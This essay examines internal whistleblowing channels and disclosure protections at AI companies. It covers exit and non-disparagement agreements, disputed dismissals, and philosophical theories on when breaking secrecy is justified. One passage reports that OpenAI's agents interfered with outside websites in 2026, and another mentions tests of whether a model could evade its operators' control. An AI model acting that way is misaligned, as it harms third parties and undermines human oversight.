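# Internal whistleblowing channels and disclosure protections in AI companies

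## What is a whistleblowing channel, and why do AI companies need one?

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation, by a current or former member, to someone who may be able to act on it. A whistleblowing channel is a route for such a disclosure, such as a hotline, a web form, a named officer or a regulator's inbox. A channel is internal if the organisation sets it up and the report goes to someone inside the organisation or acting for it. AI companies have begun to publish the rules for their internal channels. OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so, in October 2024, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported late in 2025 that Anthropic was about to follow.

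The law forbids employers to punish some of the people who report wrongdoing. It rests on an older argument about when anyone may break a confidence for the public's sake, which philosophers developed mainly for officials of democratic states. Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a different position because they stay quiet mostly on account of their contracts and their shares in the company.

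### Disagreement, leaks and resignations

An engineer who thinks a launch date is too early is blowing the whistle when she tells someone with the power to stop the launch that it would endanger people or break a safety commitment. If she only argues against the date in a meeting, loses the argument and goes back to work, she has not blown the whistle, because everyone in the room knew what they were deciding and she revealed nothing hidden. The distinction is not sharp, and employers have an interest in where it is drawn. Transformer notes that companies sometimes dispute whether the source of a damaging story is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee.

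Leaking is passing confidential information to outsiders without authorisation, whether or not the information reveals wrongdoing. Someone who sends a journalist the plans for next year's product has leaked, while someone who sends suppressed test results has both leaked and blown the whistle. The label can matter a great deal, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In October 2026 the press reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reprinted the statement and took its headline from a congressman's remark.

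The researchers do not accept that they were leaking or blowing the whistle. They say they never dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece Koch (2026) wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Korbak had been a point of contact for an external evaluator, an independent organisation that a developer lets examine its models, records or safety practices. Balesni says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to such organisations. The piece was written by people who help whistleblowers for a living, and OpenAI has published no evidence for its side.

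Resigning in protest is also different from whistleblowing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a post, viewed more than 115 million times, which said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would lead to. He exposed no concealed act, and industry leaders had already voiced the same belief on the record. A person can both resign in protest and blow the whistle. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who quit Google DeepMind in October 2026 over the company's military work, says that he had made a formal disclosure the month before about a clause in his contract.

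### Three audiences and three questions

A whistleblower can make an internal report to management, a board or an internal channel. An external report goes to a regulator, a legislator or another authority, while public disclosure goes to the press or the public at large. People inside the company can act fastest and already know its secrets, but they may be responsible for the problem being reported. An outside authority can compel answers if it has the power and expertise to do so. Secrets disclosed to the public cannot be made confidential again.

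In practice, people tend to try these audiences in that order. A journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's documents writes in the Transformer article that nearly all the whistleblowers he has dealt with had tried and failed to use an official channel before going to the press or to legislators. His experience is weak evidence of how often internal reports succeed, since people whose reports succeed have no reason to call a journalist.

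Every whistleblower protection scheme must specify whom it protects, which disclosures it covers, and who may receive them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, takes these choices from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers many US federal employees. Contractors are the hard case in AI when deciding whom to protect. Wider coverage increases accountability, but developers may then have to build more channels for people outside their staff.

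What a person may disclose depends on the disclosure threshold, which is how grave, likely or well evidenced a matter must be before disclosing it is justified or protected. Many schemes also apply a standard of reasonable belief, which protects reporters who turn out to be wrong if their belief was reasonable given what they knew. Finally, a scheme specifies which of the three audiences a reporter may disclose to and which procedure the reporter must follow. A disclosure that satisfies a scheme on all three points is a protected disclosure, which means that the law or a policy forbids retaliation for it. Retaliation is dismissal or other harmful treatment that an employer imposes because someone reported a concern.

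### What only the staff know

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models is what the developers choose to tell them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Outsiders can put questions to a released model, but they cannot see an earlier version that failed a test, learn that a test meant to run for three weeks ran for three days, or find out what a team changed between the failure and the launch. Often, only the people who trained and tested the model know these things.

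The problem is worse before release, when developers use new models on the company's own code and research and the public has nothing to examine. Many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge at that stage, which is why Transformer calls whistleblowers vital to finding them. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, interfered with several outside websites, and by Koch's account the company kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks until external investigators found it. Those agents had left traces on other people's systems, which a failure confined to the company's own network would not do.

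Executives also have reason to want a channel, because they may not know what their engineers know. A working channel brings a problem to someone who can fix it while it is small, and gives a worried employee an alternative to going to the press. But executives also fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

### What keeps them quiet

Most of OpenAI's staff work at will, a common arrangement in the United States. The company may dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not one the law forbids, but the real reason can be hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had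 nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell which account is true, so her colleagues have to guess what would happen if they objected too.

A confidentiality agreement forbids the employee to reveal non-public information, which in this industry includes nearly all the evidence of danger. An employee who wants to warn outsiders must either breach the agreement or leave out most of the evidence, which makes the warning less convincing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) lists fear of breaching such agreements as one reason staff might censor themselves even in front of reviewers the company has invited in.

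A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids criticism, including true criticism based on public facts. In autumn 2026, some Google DeepMind staff in Britain discovered that their contracts contained one with no end date. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive promised on 30 October not to enforce the clause against people who leave, and that the company had dropped the post-employment part for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. British law already voids any such term to the extent that it would stop a protected disclosure, but the term still deters anyone who would have to go to court to learn that it is void. One employee concluded: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

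Employees also receive equity, a stake in the company that they earn, or "vest", by staying for a set time. It often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, according to Business Insider. Employees who leave or lose their jobs early forfeit the unvested part. Coxon quit Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Revocable equity is worse for employees because the company can cancel what they have already earned. Equity also gives colleagues a shared financial stake in the next release, so anyone who delays it may cost them all money.

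### The exit agreements and the letter of 2024

OpenAI combined two of these pressures by asking departing employees to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause, while its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME put the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

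The news site Vox published the terms in mid-May 2024. In the passage that Willison (2024) reproduces, the ban on criticism lasts for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement exists is a violation. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was content or silenced by the agreement. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) printed that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

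Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the provision should not have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published documents that complicated his denial. According to Gizmodo, Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had reportedly signed some of the documents with the cancellation provisions, and some employees had been given only a week to either sign away their right to criticise the company or forfeit their equity.

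On 23 May OpenAI gave way and wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles published the text. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception explains why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) referred to a majority of past employees rather than all of them. Kwon apologised. OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but Hilton's case shows that it did not need to. Press coverage ended the practice, while the law, Sayidali and colleagues judge, had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

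On 4 June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them present or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, among them all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism through a person's vested economic benefits;
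2. to provide a verifiably anonymous process by which present and former staff can raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns with those same bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

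In the last principle, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it before going to the public. Until then, they claim the freedom to go to the public. This process would have to reach regulators and an independent body as well as the board, so a company could not meet the condition with an internal hotline alone.

The signatories made few revelations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The article said the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more.

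The letter also identified a problem that better contracts could not fix. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated, so an employee could be right about a grave danger and have no violation to report. Bommasani and colleagues made the same point a year later, using the example of a developer that releases a model without following its own published safety policy, which may clearly create a risk without breaking any existing law. California has since passed a statute that protects some warnings of catastrophic risk, while a federal bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

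Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer learns that her company is using a new model internally to write and run code. The company had publicly promised to complete certain safety tests before any such use, but it has not done so. As far as she knows, nobody has been harmed, and she cannot tell whether the company has broken a law as well as its promise.

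## When does democratic theory justify breaking an organisation's secrecy?

The engineer could take what she knows to her own management, a regulator or a newspaper. Disclosure to the public raises the most ethical questions of the three, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022). Most of the theory concerns an official of a democratic state who gives secret documents to the press without permission. Philosophers usually presume that the official does something wrong, and then ask what could outweigh that wrong.

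### The democratic-authority objection

Disclosure is not wrong in general just because an official promised to keep secrets or because publishing them may get people hurt. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, points out that a gangster who promises his boss to murder a rival has no duty to do it, so the weight of a promise depends partly on its content. Harm varies from one leak to the next, and careful editing can remove much of it.

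The democratic-authority objection applies even to a disclosure that hurts nobody. According to this objection, a whistleblower wrongly substitutes her own judgement for a decision that belongs equally to all citizens. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, builds it from the work of the philosopher Thomas Christiano. People who live together need a single system of laws, but they disagree widely and persistently about what it should contain, and justice requires that each have an equal say. Christiano argues that only democratic decision-making can meet all of these demands at once, so he regards the acts of an elected legislature as "the pooled exercises of the political rights of all the citizens". Elected officials hold the power to decide what the state may keep secret, so a whistleblower who publishes a secret takes that decision herself and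 claims a greater say than anyone else.

Boot thinks a whistleblower's disclosure of a secret is harder to defend than civil disobedience. Someone who breaks the law to protest against a policy leaves the policy in force and asks the majority to change it, but publishing a secret immediately undoes the decision to keep it, and no later vote can make it secret again.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar objects that a leak lets a private person settle questions of national security, which should be left to people or bodies with some endorsement from the citizens. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, describe his further worries that the whistleblower may act from malice, that the public often cannot examine her motives, and that leaks can be used to manipulate opinion. Sagar thinks she should at least give her name, so that citizens and jurors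 can ask why she did it.

The objection does not apply to internal reports. If an official tells the inspector responsible for investigating her agency, the information stays with people entitled to have it, and her report does not change who decides whether to publish it.

### What citizens cannot judge

An equal say is worth little to citizens who do not know what their government is doing. They can vote a government out over a surveillance programme only if they know the programme exists. They may have agreed, through their representatives, that the state should keep some secrets, but they cannot check whether it has used that power well in a particular case without seeing the secret.

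Legislators and courts are usually expected to check agencies on citizens' behalf, but they depend heavily on the agencies they are checking. Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of “Going Public”* (2019) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the people who assign a task cannot see how others carry it out. Employees know things about how an agency works that neither voters nor members of Congress can know. Giving overseers access to the secrets only partly solves this. In *The ethics of whistleblowing*, Bellaby (2018) argues that secret oversight of intelligence agencies adds another layer of people whom nobody observes. A committee that meets behind closed doors may be doing its job well, but the public cannot check.

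Kumar and Santoro use this point against Sagar. They grant that the whistleblower subverts an established procedure, but argue that she does not necessarily undermine democratic authority, because she gives the evidence to the citizens, in whom that authority ultimately rests, and lets them decide what to do with it. A spy who passes the same documents to a hostile government does not give citizens that decision.

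Breaking secrecy does not always override a democratic decision. Boot imagines an executive that takes its country to war without asking the legislature for the approval it needs. An official who reveals this does not put her own judgement above a collective decision, because the legislature never made one.

These replies establish that some secrets have no democratic claim to protection, but a whistleblower needs to show more than that. Suppose a government has followed every procedure and told its overseers the truth, but has kept secret a policy that one official thinks foolish. The objection still fully applies to her if she discloses it. Even an official with a better case chooses which documents citizens see, so when she appeals to their judgement she is also trying to shape it. The theorists who defend whistleblowing therefore attach conditions to their defence.

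### Delmas on political vigilantism

Delmas confines her account to government whistleblowing, by which she means the unauthorised acquisition and disclosure of a state's classified information. She classes it as "political vigilantism", which means crossing the boundary around state secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses power. The political vigilante wants the public to see where that boundary runs and question whether it should run there, whereas an ordinary vigilante takes over police work and a traitor attacks institutions that the state needs to protect itself. Boot borrows the term to describe a person who claims a superior say, although Delmas herself thinks that "arrogation of power" wrongly describes what government whistleblowers do.

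The wrong, for Delmas, lies in breaching a duty to respect the state's allocation of power, and that duty is only as strong as the state is legitimate. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008 the artist Ai Weiwei compiled and published a list of the children who had died, which the Chinese government had failed to do. Delmas sees no presumption against his act, given what she takes to be China's serious lack of legitimacy. In a democracy the presumption is strong, because the people settled the allocation of power together and set up checks on its abuse. Three things can nevertheless justify crossing the boundary when they occur together:

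- The state is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a programme or policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The whistleblower has tried lawful ways of making the matter known, unless she has reason to think them useless.
- She takes serious precautions against harm, for example by editing the documents and choosing with care who receives them.

Delmas offers these as constraints that hold other things being equal, not as a strict test. Partly failing to meet them can count against a disclosure without making it unjustified.

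Delmas's condition on the subject of the disclosure covers more than wrongdoing. Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst, leaked military records that included counts of the dead in Iraq and Afghanistan. Counting the dead was not wrong, but the White House had denied having the figures. Edward Snowden exposed a surveillance programme in 2013, while he was a contractor for the National Security Agency, and federal judges disagreed about whether it was legal. For Delmas, their disagreement does not weaken his case, because the public ought to have known that the programme existed whether or not it was legal.

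By Delmas's account, Snowden made no attempt to go up the chain of command, so he has more trouble meeting the requirement to try lawful routes. She excuses him because the government had harassed four people at the same agency who had used lawful means. One of them, Thomas Drake, had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. He later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act, though it dropped those charges just before the trial. Manning did report an incident to a superior, who told her to drop it, but her precautions against harm were poor. WikiLeaks published diplomatic cables from her without editing them first. Delmas concludes that this weakens the justification for Manning's disclosures but does not necessarily defeat it.

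An obvious objection is that the subject condition begs the question. States give the government discretion over secrets precisely so that individual officials do not decide what the public ought to know. Delmas answers that past whistleblowers have responded to gaps in public knowledge that hardly anyone would defend, and that deluded whistleblowers pose a risk that is "next to null" if they meet the other two conditions. This claim about risk is too strong, because a careful person who has complained to everyone she should and removed every name can still publish something that deserved to stay secret. She can take precautions only against the harms she foresees. The historical record is also an unreliable guide, since the disclosures that people remember tend to be the ones that mattered.

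### Kumar and Santoro's conditions

Kumar and Santoro start by conceding more to secrecy than Delmas does. They hold that when a democratic institution or public organisation has an established internal procedure for employees' concerns, bypassing it is unjustified unless the whistleblower can show why this was necessary and why other mechanisms would not have worked. Evidence that senior people are complicit or that the procedure stifles complaints would help to show this. They cite the philosopher Sissela Bok, who accepts three reasons for bypassing the regular channels: the channels do not apply to the problem, there is no time to use them, or the institution is so corrupt or coercive that it would silence a whistleblower who used them.

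A disclosure that clears this hurdle must still satisfy conditions on its content, its motive and the public interest. The content should be as informative as possible for its audience, and the whistleblower must not disclose anything she knows to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. These rules exclude the manipulative leak that Sagar fears, although true and well-documented facts can still mislead if she leaves out contrary ones.

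Kumar and Santoro propose a "harm test" for judging a whistleblower's motive. If the harm she expects to herself outweighs the advantage she might gain, her intent counts as good enough, even if some resentment is mixed in. They admit that the test cannot settle the matter alone, because a whistleblower may take a great personal risk and achieve nothing, or act entirely out of self-interest and bring criminals to justice. They do not discuss another odd consequence, which is that better legal protection leaves whistleblowers with less to lose, so fewer of them pass the test. If the law offered full protection and a small reward, almost nobody could prove good intent this way.

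Boot drops the requirement that a whistleblower's motives be pure and asks only that she believe her disclosure serves the public. The official who leaked details of Watergate may have resented missing a promotion, but the public still needed to know about the scandal. Boot's condition excludes someone who leaks documents at random to impress her friends with her security clearance and happens to expose a crime.

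The public interest is the hardest of Kumar and Santoro's conditions to define. They decline to give a general definition, though they reject the idea that it is simply the sum of what individuals want. They rely on two features of how people use the term. First, information is in the public interest if any member of the public may have an interest in knowing it, even if some turn out not to care. Second, the public interest includes the basic civil and political rights that people need to secure and enjoy everything else. A disclosure therefore meets the condition if it reveals an injustice or a violation of rights that some members of the political community have suffered without knowing it.

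This formula closely fits mass surveillance, the case that prompted much of the debate, but it fits danger less well. If an inspector learns that a dam is weaker than its owner claims, the people downstream have a strong interest in knowing, but it is not clear that anyone has violated their civil or political rights while the dam still stands. Kumar and Santoro include "potential danger to the public interest" in their opening definition of whistleblowing, but never explain how likely or grave a danger must be.

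### How can one person know?

Sagar's most serious argument is that an official who considers blowing the whistle sees only part of a policy. She may not know what constraints led her superiors to adopt it, or what enemies could do with a detail that looks harmless to her. The philosopher David Estlund argues that the best evidence that a policy is morally acceptable is that it came out of an institutional process designed to determine whether it is just. If that process is usually more reliable than the judgment of one official with a fraction of the facts, she should defer to it.

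Kumar and Santoro reply that everyone chooses with incomplete information, and that by Sagar's standard nobody could ever justifiably disclose anything. They would ask instead whether the whistleblower has evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights strong enough to outweigh her ignorance of the rest. This answers the demand for certainty but not Estlund's point, which depends only on the institution being more likely to be right than she is.

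Boot does better, partly because he explains the public interest that she is supposed to judge. He starts from an idea of the political philosopher Brian Barry. A motorist may want a higher speed limit and the parent of a small child a lower one, but both are also members of the public, the only role that everybody occupies. Boot argues that people in this role share an interest in the conditions anyone needs to form and pursue a plan of life, including the rule of law, human rights, the separation of powers and political accountability. A majority can want something that damages these conditions, so Boot does not equate the public interest with what most people want or with whatever a vote produces.

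When such interests conflict, the more fundamental condition carries more weight. Boot ranks security above privacy because people have to be alive and well to pursue anything. The size of the effects also matters, so a large gain in privacy can outweigh a small loss of security. If the two effects are about equal, the information should stay secret. The whistleblower does not have to weigh these effects correctly, because Boot holds her only to the standard of reasonable belief. He accepts that some people will escape punishment for disclosures they should not have made, because punishing honest mistakes would frighten others into silence when they are right.

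Boot proposes a criminal defence that works somewhat like self-defence. The law would still forbid the act, but the defendant could argue that hers was justified. The defence would fail unless she reasonably believed she was serving the public interest. If she did believe this but skipped the proper channels or was careless about harm, the court would probably reduce her sentence instead of acquitting her. As of 2019, Boot knew of no country that legally protected people from retaliation for disclosing classified material to the media.

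Sagar doubts that anyone has a firm basis for weighing security against accountability. Boot replies that judges already do comparable work in hate speech cases, where they weigh free expression against a harm that is often vague. A more practical difficulty is that nobody can estimate how likely a harm is from a ranking of values, and by Boot's own account the parties usually dispute that likelihood. Governments say that a whistleblower did more damage than she foresaw, and rarely that she cared too much about privacy. Boot puts the burden of proving this damage on the government, but the government's evidence may itself be secret. At Manning's trial, as Delmas reports, the prosecution argued in closed session that the cables had put people in danger, and the number of those people never became public.

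The strongest answer to Sagar is that some disclosures require the whistleblower to know much less. Boot observes that disagreement about a policy's merits is no argument against disclosure if the wrong lies in how the government adopted or concealed it. An official who reveals that a surveillance programme exists needs to know that it affects everyone's basic rights and that nobody has told the public, but not whether it is wise. The official in the war example needs to know that the legislature never voted. An insider can often be sure of facts like these, and Estlund's reason for deference no longer applies, because the process that was supposed to judge better than she could did not take place. Her justification extends only as far as her knowledge, so she may reveal that the government bypassed the process, and as much detail as people need to believe it, but not the battle plans.

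### A last resort and an ordinary duty

Boot, Delmas, and Kumar and Santoro all describe whistleblowing as an exceptional act by one person. In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) call such accounts "extrema ratio" (last resort) views, which hold that whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of conscience, justified when ordinary remedies fail. Defenders of the last-resort view often model whistleblowing on civil disobedience, as Delmas does, but the chapter *Charting Dissent* disputes the comparison and treats political whistleblowing as a distinct form of civil dissent.

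Ceva and Bocchiola contrast this with duty-based theories, which they call "deontic". On the organisational-duty view, whistleblowing is part of the ordinary work of an organisation's members, through which the organisation answers for what it does and corrects itself. *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within* (Bocchiola and Ceva, 2021) calls it a "normalized resort". The argument rests on an ethics of office, in which people who hold a position in an institution share responsibility for how it works. Oversight should therefore fall primarily to the institution's own members, before any outside watchdog. An earlier book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2018), argued that one person's dissent can be praiseworthy without being a duty, and that the duty arises within an organisation's practices of public accountability.

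Under the two views, an organisation has different responsibilities before anything has gone wrong. On the last-resort view, whether a person may go public depends on whether she had a lawful alternative worth trying. An organisation that wants to hold her to its channels must therefore provide ones that could work, because a useless channel gives her an excuse to go elsewhere. Delmas likewise concludes that governments should make internal channels more responsive, so that fewer people resort to leaks, and extend legal protection to workers who lack it.

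On the organisational-duty view, an organisation must provide an internal channel as part of running an accountable institution. If members must scrutinise what the organisation does, they need someone to report to who is obliged to answer. An organisation without such a channel is therefore already at fault, even if it never has a scandal and none of its staff ever wants to talk to a journalist. The threshold for speaking is also lower, because someone who reports a fault in the ordinary course of her work has not breached secrecy and so does not have to show that the fault is grave enough to justify a breach.

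Ceva and Bocchiola recommend using the two views together, and illustrate this with Snowden. A last-resort theorist asks whether he was justified in going to the press. An organisational-duty theorist would also ask why four people before him could report their concerns by lawful means with so little result. Hardly anyone needs the last resort when ordinary reporting works, and a failure of ordinary reporting is the evidence a whistleblower needs to show that she had no better option.

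Both views have trouble accounting for unequal power within an organisation. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* contains an argument against making disclosure a common practice. On this argument, disclosure should remain a last resort, and a theory that assigns the duty to all officeholders overlooks how much they differ in their capacity to stop wrongdoing. A junior analyst and a head of department, for example, do not bear the same responsibility for a cover-up. In *Why Would I Be a Whistleblower?*, Henschke contrasts the moral reasons for speaking out with the usual outcome, in which the whistleblower suffers serious harm and perhaps nothing changes. If the people at the top are the wrongdoers, an organisation can correct itself only with their cooperation.

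The disagreement over whether whistleblowing should be normal is partly about which disclosures the term covers. An organisation can make internal reports routine without weakening democratic authority, as the inspector's case showed. If public disclosure also became routine, the democratic-authority objection would again apply in full. The two views are therefore most compatible if the ordinary duty covers reports within an organisation and to its overseers, and public disclosure remains an exception.

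The last-resort view is difficult to apply because somebody must decide when ordinary remedies have failed. The organisation can always say that the whistleblower should have waited another month or written to one more committee, and she can always reply that this would have been useless. Boot lets her act if she reasonably believes that the other routes would fail or would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This is fair to her, but in a badly run organisation almost everyone could hold that belief.

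### The engineer's choice

The engineer's company is using its new model without the safety tests it had promised. Delmas expressly sets corporate whistleblowing aside. Whether a company's secrecy deserves respect similar to a state's is a separate question, but we will assume for now that it does.

None of the theories gives her a reason to keep quiet inside the company. On the organisational-duty view, she should report the missing tests now, as part of her job, without waiting to find out whether the model is dangerous or the company has broken a law. Her managers, on this view, owe her an answer. The last-resort theorists would also want her to try an internal channel first, because she will need to have done so, or had good reason not to, if she later takes the matter outside the company.

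The two accounts differ on whether this matter could justify going to a newspaper at all. It fits Delmas's subject condition well because the company told the public that testing would come first, so people now believe something false about a matter they have reason to debate. That would be true even if the model later proved harmless. Her case fits Kumar and Santoro's formula poorly. She has good evidence and probably stands to lose far more than she could gain, but she would struggle to name anyone whose rights the company has violated.

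Boot's answer depends on what the tests were for. If they were meant to find out whether the model could damage outside systems or evade its operators' control, a reasonable person might well conclude that skipping them was a grave wrong that threatened people's safety. No reasonable person would conclude this about tests of how tidy the model's code was. If she believed this reasonably but went straight to the press, she could hope for a lighter penalty at most.

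Now suppose she reports the matter and her manager tells her to forget it. Boot would next send her to an independent oversight body, unless she reasonably thinks that this would be futile or too dangerous for her, or that people are at imminent risk. Kumar and Santoro would ask why each route she has not yet tried could not work. Delmas would let her consider what happened to colleagues who complained before her, as Delmas did for Snowden. That evidence may be hard to interpret, as in the disputed dismissal of OpenAI's safety executive.

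Her position is strongest if she claims no more than she knows. She can show what the company promised, when it began to use the model, and that it had not run the tests by then. She cannot show that the model is unsafe, so under Kumar and Santoro's rules on evidence she should not say that it is. She can make her case without revealing how the model works or handing over any of its code, which also limits the harm a disclosure might do.

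## Is speaking up an individual's free choice or a duty to the public?

The engineer whose company skipped its promised tests could also say nothing. She has unvested shares, her colleagues want the release, and she is not certain that the tests matter. If whistleblowing is an expression of conscience, she is free to decide whether to speak and whom to tell. But if it serves the public's claim to know about dangers, her preferences count for much less, and her silence may wrong the people at risk. Most writers on the subject want some freedom and some duty, but they disagree about where the freedom ends. The answer affects what an employer may demand of its staff.

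### Dissent, disloyalty and accusation

In the early 1980s Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as a combination of dissent, disloyalty and accusation. The whistleblower publicly disagrees with people who have authority over her, acts against her own side, and blames particular people. According to *Charting Dissent*, Bok uses disloyalty and accusation to distinguish whistleblowing from civil disobedience. A protester who blocks a road to oppose a law betrays no colleague and accuses no specific official. An act can be both, as when former CIA agents openly broke their oath of secrecy by publishing books about practices they thought unlawful and dangerous.

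Bok attaches an obligation to each element of whistleblowing. As a dissenter, the whistleblower must get her facts right and consider whether speaking will benefit the public. Because she is being disloyal to her colleagues, she should first look for a way to fix the problem inside the organization. She also owes fairness to the people she accuses, whose reputations she could damage. These obligations govern how she speaks once she has decided to, but they do not settle whether she may stay silent.

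### When silence is wrong

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, took up that question with engineers and dangerous products in mind. On his account, an employee may go public if she meets three conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has exhausted the procedures inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

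She has a duty to go public only if she meets two more:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

An employee who meets De George's first three conditions but not the last two is free to choose whether to speak up, mostly because of what she could suffer for it. Colleagues often treat whistleblowers badly, and CIO Wiki, a business reference site, derives the exemption from a general rule that nobody has to make huge sacrifices for other people's interests, even important ones. But an employer can shrink the duty. If it lets staff keep few documents and makes them afraid of dismissal, hardly any of them will meet the last two conditions and so have a duty to speak up. De George's conditions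 for permission are also too lax in one respect, since they do not require documents at all. Bok's demand for accuracy seems right even for someone who has no duty to speak up.

The engineer would struggle to meet De George's first condition, because he wrote it for known defects and she knows only that nobody has run the tests.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis (1996) thinks that this standard theory fits real whistleblowers badly, with "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule". The theory treats whistleblowing as the sort of help that a decent person gives when it does not require too much sacrifice, but whistleblowing usually requires a great deal. The theory also requires a threat of serious harm, although many whistleblowers expose wrongs that injure nobody or disasters that have already happened. Finally, it justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents,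 but whistleblowers often prevent none.

Davis tests his theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued unsuccessfully against the launch in January 1986 and later told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony could not save the crew, who were already dead, so Davis bases the duty to speak on complicity rather than harm. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. *Speaking Truth to Power?* (Jing, 2023) explains that taking part is wrong whatever the consequences, so she may have to speak even if she expects nobody to listen. In Boisjoly's case, silence could have helped his employer give the commission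 a misleading account.

A defender of De George could reply that people who speak when they did not have to are no counterexample to a rule about when people must, and that testimony about one disaster may prevent the next. Davis's theory also has a gap. A cleaner who finds a suppressed test report in a bin has contributed nothing to the fraud, so under the complicity theory he may throw the report away, though he could save lives with it. An employee who does contribute might clear herself by resigning quietly, which leaves the danger in place. It seems better to keep both ideas, because harm explains why outsiders have a claim to the information and complicity explains why that claim weighs more heavily on the engineer than on the cleaner.

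### Conscience and fearless speech

Arguments from conscience start with the speaker instead of the people at risk, and Kumar and Santoro examine several in *Charting Dissent*. They deny that free speech gives an employee a right to blow the whistle, because the freedom she has as a citizen does not excuse her from a contract she made as an employee. Any such right would have to belong to her as a member of the organisation. The argument from autonomy, which they take from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that the state should protect actions that express a person's essential goals, so that nobody has to be "false to their moral convictions". The argument from freedom of conscience is that the state should not interfere with deeply held convictions or, in some versions, with the conduct they require.

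These arguments work well for a doctor who declines to perform an abortion or a conscript who declines to serve. The law can often exempt such people with little disruption, because enough others will comply. A disclosure, however, changes what everyone else knows and may stop a project for people who had no objection to it, so the speaker's sincerity alone cannot justify disclosing. Sincerity is also hard to test. R. F. Card, whom Kumar and Santoro cite on conscientious objection in medicine, would require objectors to show others that their views are at least reasonable. The engineer can ask to move to another project on grounds of conscience without proving anything about the model, but she needs some further reason to tell outsiders about it.

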